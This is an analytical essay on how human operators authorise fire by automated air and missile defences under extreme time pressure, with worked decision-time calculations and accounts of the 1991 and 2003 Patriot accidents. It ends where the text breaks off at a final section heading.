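# Human authorisation of autonomous weapons under extreme time pressure, and the limits of testing before deployment

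## How air and missile defences are authorised to fire

Air and missile defences detect aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones in flight and destroy them before they reach the ship, base or town under attack. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence designs, that at least 89 states operate such systems. They are among the most heavily automated weapons in service because the defender may have only minutes or seconds to respond. During the Second World War, gunners tracked each aircraft by hand, and even an advanced gunsight calculated only how far ahead of it to aim. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left too little time for that, so designers had computers detect objects, sort them, rank them by danger and, in some settings, fire at them.

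People remain at the consoles, but can they exercise real control in the time available? Where they cannot, is testing before deployment enough to justify relying on the machine? Both answers depend on procedure, chiefly who has to approve what, and how long before the shot.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies towards an air base that a Patriot battery protects. Patriot is an American ground-based system, and a battery consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. The crew has set the system to fire only with their approval. The steps below follow the sequence in the U.S. Army (2020) field manual on air and missile defence; other services use other names for much the same steps.

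Detection is automatic. The radar searches its sector continuously, and when it picks up an object, the computer opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, speed, course and presumed identity. Beforehand, people choose where the radar stands and which way it faces, and enter the routes that friendly and civilian aircraft should follow.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria for aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and other kinds of object. Identification is a separate task, which is to determine whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile. The battery sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft with working equipment returns the right code. The crew can add information that radar does not measure, such as a flight plan, a call from another unit,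 or the knowledge that a damaged friendly aircraft is on its way home.

The next step is threat evaluation. The computer predicts where the object is going and when it will arrive, ranks it among the other tracks, and pairs it with a launcher. The operator sees the ranking and a recommendation, checks them against the rules in force, asks a higher headquarters for permission if the rules require it, and gives the command to engage. In this setting, the missile does not launch until the operator gives that command.

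The crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the U.S. Army has different orders for stopping an engagement. "Hold fire" means that the crew must stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in the air from intercepting. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets those missiles fly on. The crew cannot call back a burst from a gun or a Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch. Finally, the crew and computer assess the result. If time allows, they do this before firing again; otherwise, they fire two or more missiles almost together without checking in between.

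By the time the operator decides whether to fire, the machine has supplied almost all the information on the screen, including the presence of an object, what it is, where it is going and how urgent it is. The operator can add outside knowledge and question the machine's assessment, but both take time.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the setting in the example, the system recommends a target and fires only if the operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, treats switching modes as a change in the operator's job in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The operator is usually said to be "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode, making the firing decision, and "on the loop" in automatic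 mode, monitoring the system and able to intervene. American policy makes a similar distinction between "semi-autonomous" and "human-supervised" weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The main difference between the modes is that if the crew does nothing, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear in practice, because an approval that a person must give at machine speed amounts to a veto with a time limit. That fairly describes an operator who has no time to check and approves whatever comes up. But it understates the importance of the default, because an operator who hesitates in semi-automatic mode still prevents a shot, which matters a good deal when the target is an airliner.

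Automatic mode exists for attacks that crews may be unable to handle shot by shot. According to Hawley, intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too brief for humans to take part directly, and in a mass raid a crew that insisted on approving every shot could fall hopelessly behind. Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where classification and identification errors are much more likely, and when the army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

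According to an older Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. Hawley does not deny this, but he complains that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer the process while it runs.

The modes rely on two kinds of authorisation. Under engagement-by-engagement authorisation, a person must approve each firing. Under advance authorisation, a person switches on a system within set limits of place, time and target type, and it then fires without further approval. Warships have extensive provisions for advance authorisation. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the specification for the U.S. Navy's combat-system manuals, covers manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, as well as "doctrine", meaning instructions that the crew enters beforehand to adjust and select the ship's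 automated reactions.

A commander who authorises fire in advance may have hours to decide, but approves a description of targets, such as any fast object approaching low from the north during the next six hours. The system then determines which real objects fit that description. If it misclassifies one, the only remaining safeguard is a person who notices the error in time to intervene.

### Who may give permission

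The operator who presses the button often carries out someone else's decision. In an American joint operation, the authority to fire belongs to the overall commander, who normally exercises it through an area air defence commander, usually the same officer who runs the air campaign. The air defence commander can delegate the power to authorise fire through regions and sectors down to a battalion, battery or even a single team. The power to declare a track hostile is separate, and the U.S. Army normally keeps it at the highest level that can manage the engagement.

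Under centralised control, a unit must ask permission to fire at each target. Under decentralised control, it fires according to the rules while a higher headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary. The manual also uses the term "autonomous operations" for when a unit has lost all contact with its superiors and its human commander must decide alone. The term has nothing to do with automation.

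These arrangements are separate from the machine's mode, and the two together determine how many people must agree before it fires. A semi-automatic battery under centralised control needs two people to agree, while an automatic battery under decentralised control needs nobody once someone has switched it on. Authority to fire Patriot has tended to be held at a high level. Hawley reports that as of 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot, a restriction that dated from the 2003 Iraq war. By contrast, the U.S. Army delegates engagements against small drones and rockets to the lowest level because there is no time to wait for an answer from above. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) likewise leaves defence against rockets, artillery and mortars to the ground commander.

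Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, limit this authority whoever holds it. For air defence, their most practical part is the weapons control status, which commanders can set for a weapon, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft. At "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. "Weapons tight", the normal status, permits fire at targets identified as hostile. "Weapons free" permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Units may fire in self-defence under any status, although U.S. Air Force doctrine cautions that this may not extend to defending others.

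The weapons control status affects whether defenders may fire at an aircraft that does not answer an IFF challenge. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence, because the transponder may have failed, the aircraft's crew may have loaded the wrong code, or the aircraft may be neutral. At "weapons free", silence can still be enough to permit firing, since defenders may engage any aircraft not identified as friendly. Even "weapons tight" gives less protection than it appears to, because the U.S. Army lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile.

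Ballistic missiles have such a distinctive flight path that the rules rely on it, and forces generally presume any such missile to be hostile. Once the computer has classified a track as a ballistic missile, that more or less settles whose it is. This makes the decision simpler but riskier in one respect, because a friendly aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile also loses the identification check.

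### The systems that recur

Patriot entered service in 1984 as a defence against aircraft, and upgrades from 1988 onwards enabled it to engage ballistic missiles as well. The PAC-3 version destroys its target by colliding with it. Aegis does a comparable job at sea but defends against a much wider range of threats, connecting a warship's radar, computers and weapons to counter those in the air, on the surface and under water. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and the system's core is its computer-based "command and decision" element.

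Ships carry Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, as a last defence against missiles. The American navy developed it after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967. By 2017 the manufacturers had built more than 850 for over twenty states. In automatic mode it detects targets and fires by itself within preset limits. A land-based version shoots at rockets and mortar shells.

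Iron Dome is an Israeli missile system that defends against short-range rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each one will land, so the battery can save its interceptors for those heading for people or property.

Counter-drone weapons include guns, small missiles, interceptor drones, and jammers that cut a drone's radio link or confuse its navigation. Jamming can disable a drone without destroying it, so jamming one by mistake may do less harm than mistakenly launching a missile. The targets are small, cheap and often slow, and may arrive in large numbers.

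These systems all protect a place or a ship against an incoming threat. Loitering munitions, by contrast, are drones with a warhead that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. A Stinger also steers itself, but towards an aircraft that a soldier has chosen, whereas some loitering munitions can recognise a target themselves. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, notes that people usually approve loitering munitions' attacks, though the weapons appear capable of striking without approval. Authorising an attack in advance is a different decision with these weapons, because the person who launches one may not know which object it will find, or exactly where.

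### Written rules and learned ones

Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx were developed using rule-based automation. Programmers wrote criteria that assign an object to a class if, for example, it exceeds a certain speed and follows a certain path. Other engineers can read and challenge these criteria. The criteria work well in expected cases but are unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones, a weakness Hawley calls brittleness. A fixed threshold puts every object on one side or the other, even a kind of object the programmers didn't anticipate.

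A machine-learned component derives its criteria from examples instead of using rules written by developers. Developers give the software many examples, such as images with the vehicles labelled, and an algorithm adjusts many thousands or millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels. Computer vision in loitering munitions generally works this way. Such a component can handle inputs too varied for a written rule, but no one can inspect it to find out why it mistook a tractor for a tank, and evidence about its reliability has to come mostly from trials. Retraining can also change its behaviour, which is why American policy requires renewed testing after such a change.

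The term "artificial intelligence" is used for both written rules and learned components. Bode and Watts record that Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that many American weapons from 15 or 20 years earlier contained artificial intelligence. Many systems combine the two methods, for instance by using a learned component to recognise an object and written rules to determine whether the weapon may fire at it.

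Most of the accident record concerns rule-based systems. Its evidence about crews still applies fairly well to newer weapons, because an operator who has to catch the rare mistake of a usually reliable machine faces much the same task however the software reaches its answer. But the record cannot be used to predict how often newer software will err, or on what kinds of object.

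## The time available to decide, and the errors that haste produces

The time available to stop a missile runs from the first usable detection to the last moment when firing can still stop it. For a missile flying low over the sea, a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate this time.

### From the radar horizon to a time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly towards the surface, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it really is. With that correction, the formula in RF Essentials, an online radio-engineering reference, reduces to:

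horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in metres

Take an illustrative ship with its antenna 20 m above the water, and a missile skimming the waves at 5 m. The missile comes into view about 27.6 km away. The ship's interceptors fly at 900 m/s and have to meet the missile at least 5 km out, because an interceptor needs some distance to turn and arm, and because wreckage from a closer hit could still strike the ship. The time left for everything before launch is then:

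time budget = (horizon − intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − intercept distance ÷ interceptor speed

A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to cover the 22.6 km from the horizon to the intercept point. The interceptor takes nearly 6 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch it within about 70 seconds. A missile flying at 900 m/s covers the same distance in 25 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds to launch.

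The crew has less time than this because the computer needs several sightings to form a track. A radar that turns ten times a minute sees each object once every six seconds. If the computer needs three sightings, the third comes 12 seconds after the first. Against the faster missile, that leaves only 8 seconds to classify the object, identify it and make the decision. Turning the antenna faster would shorten the wait, but according to the radar training text *Antenna Height And Speed*, it also shortens the detection range because the beam rests on each target for less time.

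The time a crew has to decide depends partly on equipment its navy bought years earlier. Raising the antenna to 30 m would let the ship detect the missile about 4 km farther away, but this adds only 14 seconds against the slower missile and less than 5 against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would have a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile. At 300 m/s, detection at that range would give the ship nearly 13 minutes before the missile reached the intercept point, provided the radar can distinguish the missile from the waves and the aircraft can pass the track to the ship.

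### Keeping a second shot in reserve

The crew may want to fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire a second only if it missed. The second must still meet the missile 5 km from the ship, so the first has to meet it farther out. If checking takes 5 seconds, the first intercept against the 300 m/s missile must happen about 8.2 km from the ship, and the crew has to launch within 56 seconds instead of 70.

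Against the 900 m/s missile, the first intercept would have to happen 14.5 km out to leave time to check the result and fire again. The ship would need to launch that first interceptor about 1.5 seconds before the missile came over the horizon, so neither a human nor a machine could react fast enough. The crew can still fire two interceptors together, but this uses two on every target, including those that one would have stopped.

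Two interceptors that each have an 80% chance of hitting will stop a missile 96% of the time if their misses are independent, but that is a strong assumption. The American Physical Society (2025) warns in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* that extra interceptors do not help when the failures come from a shared design flaw or when the defence cannot tell the warhead from the objects around it.

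### More targets than one person can approve

If twenty missiles arrive together and the ship has 60 seconds to fire at them, one operator who takes 10 seconds per approval can approve six engagements. In semi-automatic mode, the ship does not fire at the other fourteen. To approve all twenty, the operator would have 3 seconds for each, or the ship would need four operators who never duplicate one another's work. With a single operator, the computer's ranking largely determines which six tracks a human looks at.

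Some defences can reduce the number of targets in a raid before anyone has to approve a shot. In *Golden Dome*, the physicist Lamb (2026) estimates that Iron Dome engages only about half of the rockets fired at Israeli targets. Halving a raid of twenty still leaves ten, four more than the operator can handle.

The shortage of time is worse for nuclear missiles, even in attacks that planners call limited. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) cites an estimate that an unauthorised attack by one Russian submarine could involve 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. Approving a shot at every warhead, at 10 seconds each, would take nearly 17 minutes, which is most of the 20 to 30 minutes that such warheads typically spend in space. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, checking every object at the same rate would take about three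 hours.

A commander can avoid this by giving one order for the whole raid, such as to engage everything approaching from the north. That replaces twenty decisions with one, but it is in effect advance authorisation given at very short notice, and nobody separately checks for an airliner that has strayed into the group.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold for firing

A defender can err by letting a hostile object through, which is a miss, or by firing at a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Firing on weaker evidence reduces misses but increases false alarms, and requiring stronger evidence does the reverse, so the defender needs better information to reduce both.

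How strong the evidence should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *M* the harm if a hostile object gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a harmless one. Firing does less expected harm than holding back when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the interceptor misses hostile and harmless objects equally often, its misses do not change this threshold, because both sides of the comparison shrink by the same proportion. The threshold rises if the interceptor hits hostile objects less often than harmless ones, for example because an airliner is an easier target than a fast missile.

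*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough estimates of the deaths from each of a Patriot crew's two possible errors. Failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, and shooting down a friendly military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With 1,000 deaths for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, the threshold for firing is about a 1% probability that the track is a hostile missile, so a crew following the formula would fire at a track that was 98% likely to be friendly. Few commanders would accept that, and the figure for a miss is realistic only if the missile carries something like a chemical warhead or lands in a crowd. For an airliner with 300 people aboard and a missile that would kill 30, the threshold is 91%.

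Bertuccelli doubted that real crews reasoned this way. Patriot operators had seen false targets on their screens, yet they seemed neither to demand more evidence nor to lose trust in the system. He suggested that any adequate account would have to include time and pressure. This is conjecture, because he worked from public reports and did not measure any crews.

The formula also explains why armed forces can reasonably issue warnings on weaker evidence than they would require to fire. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes an American doctrine for missile warning in regional theatres that accepts the risk of false warnings to gain time to alert the people in danger. A false warning may send troops to shelter unnecessarily, but there is no interceptor in flight to recall.

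### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its alarms

How far a crew should trust a classifier's alarm depends on both its accuracy in trials and the base rate, the share of tracks that really are hostile. Suppose one track in 500 is hostile, and a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 50,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 499 of the 49,900 harmless tracks, so about 17% of its 598 alarms are correct.

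In a battle where half of all tracks are hostile, the same classifier flags 495 hostile tracks and 5 harmless ones out of 1,000, so 99% of its alarms are correct. A crew that learned to trust the machine in a simulator full of incoming missiles could carry that trust into airspace where it is badly misplaced. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries operated where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

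When one track in 500 is hostile, 99% of alarms will be correct only if the classifier wrongly flags no more than about one harmless track in 50,000, a false-alarm rate 500 times lower than before.

### What waiting buys and costs

A crew that has time can check an alarm by other means. In the example with 598 alarms, suppose the crew radios every flagged aircraft, and 90% of the harmless ones answer but none of the hostile ones do. About 50 harmless aircraft stay silent along with the 99 hostile ones, so the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile rises from 17% to about 66%. This is still below the 91% threshold for the airliner. A second check, such as asking air traffic control for flight plans, might clear 90% of the remaining harmless aircraft and raise the probability to 95%.

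The benefit of a second check depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. An aircraft that has lost electrical power may answer neither the IFF challenge nor the radio call, and the second silence then adds little information.

Waiting to fire adds no risk at first, but then the risk rises suddenly. In the example of the 300 m/s missile, the ship can hold fire for 56 seconds and still have time for two shots. After that it has time for only one, and with interceptors that hit 80% of the time, the chance that the missile gets through rises from 4% to 20%. After 70 seconds it has no shot left. The track forms at 12 seconds, so if each check takes 15 seconds, the crew can complete two before the 56-second deadline. Against the 900 m/s missile, the crew doesn't have time for even one check.

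On the same figures, a veto in automatic mode adds real control only when the operator has time to examine the tracks. Designers can make the machine display the planned shot and hold fire until the last moment that preserves a second attempt, which gives the operator 44 seconds without giving up a shot. An operator who needs 10 seconds to examine a track has ample time if only one or two tracks need attention. With twenty tracks, the operator can examine only four, and the machine fires at the other sixteen unexamined. Against the faster missile, the veto period is 8 seconds, which is too short to examine even one track.

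A longer veto period is also not enough on its own. If the operator sees only the classifier's output and has no flight plan, radio or second sensor to consult, the extra time just lets them re-examine the same evidence. The command to stop must also work, as it does for a Patriot missile in flight but not for bullets already fired.

### Ballistic and hypersonic missiles

Bertuccelli put the flight times of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles at 3 to 4 minutes for the Al Samoud and 6 to 7 minutes for the Al Hussein. He broke the Patriot sequence into about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total of 50 to 100 seconds is shorter than even the Al Samoud's flight, but the interceptor also needs time to reach its target. Identification varies most in length and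 is the easiest step for a crew under pressure to cut.

An intercontinental missile takes longer to arrive. According to Lamb, its engines burn for 2 to 5 minutes in the boost phase, its warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes in midcourse, and they fall back through the atmosphere in less than a minute in the terminal phase. The American Physical Society notes that midcourse may be long enough for more than one interception attempt, but no test of the American ground-based system has had it fire, check the result and fire again.

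The midcourse phase is long, but several more minutes of watching may not help the defence tell a light balloon from a heavy warhead, because the two follow the same path in the vacuum of space. Air drag separates them only in the terminal phase, when the defence has almost no time left.

Hypersonic glide vehicles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, can manoeuvre, and travel much lower than a ballistic warhead for most of their flight. The formulas give a rough estimate of the time a crew has to decide. For an illustrative vehicle at a height of 40 km and a speed of 2 km/s, the horizon of the ship's radar is about 840 km. If the interceptor averages 1.5 km/s and meets the vehicle 50 km away, the crew has about 6 minutes. If the radar can detect the vehicle only within 300 km, the crew has about 90 seconds. The vehicle may also turn in the meantime, which can invalidate the predicted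 intercept point.

### Boost-phase defence and Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, and the original plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Hitting a missile this early would destroy it before it released its warheads and decoys, but it leaves by far the least time to decide. Lamb allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to compute its initial path, and 30 to work out whether the rocket is a long-range missile on an attack path, a test or a space launch. That leaves 45 to 75 seconds for the interceptor to arrive.

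The table applies these steps to the burn times Lamb gives. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, the first with the 30 seconds for identification and the second without.

| Missile and target | Burn time needed | Interceptor flight time with identification | Interceptor flight time without identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean Hwasong-18, Seattle | 158 s | 83 s | 113 s |
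| North Korean Hwasong-18, Fairbanks | 137 s | 62 s | 92 s |
| Russian Yars, Seattle | 150 s | 75 s | 105 s |
| Submarine-launched missile, a U.S. city | 100 s | 25 s | 55 s |

Lamb calls an intercept within 25 seconds a practical impossibility. Skipping the identification step would give the interceptor 55 seconds, which is within the range of times he gives for an ordinary boost-phase intercept. The temptation to skip identification is therefore strongest with missiles that an adversary can fire from the shortest distance.

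Others allow more time. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Cipher Brief, allows 30 seconds or more to detect and track a launch, then roughly 150 seconds for the interceptor to strike. He sets aside no separate time for identifying the rocket, so any time people spend on that has to come out of the 150 seconds.

Designers can allow more time for a decision by adding interceptors. A slower decision means that an interceptor must already be closer to the missile's launch site, and because satellites keep moving, this requires more of them in orbit. Williams and Dahlgren (2022) mapped the coverage of a 4 km/s interceptor with delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds before launch. Cutting the delay from 75 to 30 seconds extends the interceptor's reach by up to 180 km. A comparison by the Arms Control Association includes two versions of one constellation whose listed assumptions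 differ only in decision time. With no time to decide, the constellation needs 1,000 interceptors and costs $278 billion over 20 years; with 30 seconds, it needs 2,000 and costs $542 billion, or almost $9 billion more for each second of decision time.

Lamb's conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) estimates that, with 30 seconds to assess the situation, defending the continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against a salvo of ten. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for ten missiles is much lower, at 7,800 satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has told Congress he will not build boost-phase interceptors if they are unaffordable or cannot be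 scaled up.

Guetlein said in September 2026 that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that he doesn't say who would set the level of automation, or which engagements the machine would refuse at that level. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and they offer Israel's automatic rocket warnings as a model. Those warnings are a weak guide to firing, however, because a mistaken siren is far less serious than a mistaken interception of a Russian rocket.

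Base rates give Guetlein's approach some support. Nearly every large rocket launched in peacetime is a test or a space launch, so most alarms would be false and a human check would be valuable. In a large war, most alarms could be real. But the first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, is supposed to deter a surprise attack on American leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* (2026). That stage relies mostly on existing systems, which allow minutes for a decision. If orbital interceptors are added later, a surprise attack would arrive while the slider was still at its peacetime setting, and a person would have about 30 seconds to identify the launch.

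The opposite mistake is at least as serious. Commanders might automate the system because they wrongly believe that war has begun. Almost no launches would be hostile, so almost every alarm would still be false, but a person would no longer check each one.

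## The Patriot accidents of 1991 and 2003

In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews followed procedures meant for heavy missile attack while thousands of friendly aircraft flew overhead. They shot down two of those aircraft, killing three airmen.

### How automatic mode became routine

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a very high risk of error.

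Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal setting from the start. Hawley worked on studies that argued against using it on aircraft, and the Army's early guidance was also against this. The Army kept the mode in the system anyway, since the software already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud short-range ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to intercept them. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came home confident in the system, though that confidence rested on a disputed record. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished news report, the military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80%, but Congress's General Accounting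 Office (GAO) later found that Patriots had intercepted at most 4 of 47 Scuds.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, but he says he persuaded nobody. The Army then shortened training and put less experienced people in its crews. Hawley says a senior warrant officer who helped investigate the 2003 accidents told him the paper had predicted all of it. He is describing his own ignored warning, and the 1992 version was never published, so outsiders cannot verify all of this.

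### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The Scud that killed the 28 soldiers hit their barracks near Dhahran and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 others. Six Patriot batteries protected the area's airfields and ports. One of them, Alpha Battery, was responsible for the air base. It was switched on but did not fire, because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the fault to the way the computer kept time.

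When the radar first detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be on the next scan. It then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small window around that point. If an echo appeared inside the window, the computer confirmed the object as a Scud and began to track it. To place the window, the computer needed the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection.

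The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and stored the count as a whole number. Before the computer could use the count in the prediction, it had to convert it into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers had room for only 24 bits. The converted time therefore came out slightly too small. Working back from GAO's figures, the loss was about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted. There are 36,000 tenths in an hour, so:

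clock error in seconds ≈ 0.000000095 × 36,000 × hours running

This comes to about 0.0034 seconds an hour, which would not matter with a slow target. A Scud covers a lot of ground in a third of a second, though, and the window moved off target by roughly the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO calculated the effect as follows:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the window |
|---|---|---|
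| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO elsewhere puts a Scud's speed at around 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift at 100 hours about 575 m, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. The Army's Patriot office told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the window has shifted by 50%. GAO calculated that this would happen after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

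The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. American units had no such data of their own, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and U.S. commanders feared that attaching an external one might shut the system down. The engineers had designed Patriot to move around Europe and stay in one place for only a few hours, and Army officials assumed that few users were running it for eight hours or more. They wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

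The crew could have cleared the error by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. They needed an instruction to do this at least every 20 hours. The Patriot office could have calculated that interval from the Israeli data (8 hours × 50 ÷ 20), but never did.

The computer at Dhahran never presented the crew with a Scud to fire at, so it made no difference whether a person had to approve each shot or could only veto it. The people who could have prevented the deaths had days to act. The fault was very small in the short runs the designers had expected, and the Army carried out an endurance test for similar faults only after the war.

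### The British Tornado

In 2003 the United States and its allies sent about 60 Patriot batteries to the Iraq war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew of a nearby battery saw the symbol for one heading straight towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's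 *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which draws on the wreckage, the flight recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The criteria were loose because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two kinds of IFF might have identified the aircraft. The battery's equipment for the encrypted kind, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some such failures gave the aircrew no warning. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's equipment successfully before engine start, but there was no firm evidence that it had responded to any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted kind, Mode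 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Those codes would not have helped if the Tornado's entire transponder had lost power, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

The crew also could not consult battalion headquarters quickly, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to radio through a neighbouring battery. Without the equipment, they could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

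Early press reports blamed the aircrew's route. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights, and suggested that the route might have been different if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

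Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. He mentions this only in passing, while discussing ballistic missiles, so the British inquiry's figure of one minute seems more reliable. A minute would have been enough for a useful check. The inquiry board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

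### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby, so that the computer could select targets to engage but could not launch a missile.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a U.S. Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Below him, Patriot batteries were protecting American troops near Karbala. Two of them reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their command post, but there was no missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher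 to become ready would fire.

The battery launched two interceptors. By Hawley's account, an interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, detected nothing there, and locked on to the F/A-18. White reported the launches by radio and tried to evade. His father, cited by NBC News Clone, said the interceptors destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

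Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a different account of the human role, from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In that account a person skipped a check, and better training might have prevented the accident, whereas in Hawley's account the system had no such check once the launchers were ready. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, published only a summary of its findings, including that staff had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to ready. That finding and the Army's later change to the controls both fit Hawley's account slightly better.

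If Hawley is right, the second accident resulted from the precaution taken after the first. Standby gave the commanders a second look before firing, but it did so by making a routine order to prepare work as an order to fire, and at least one officer under pressure did not realise this.

### Two out of eleven

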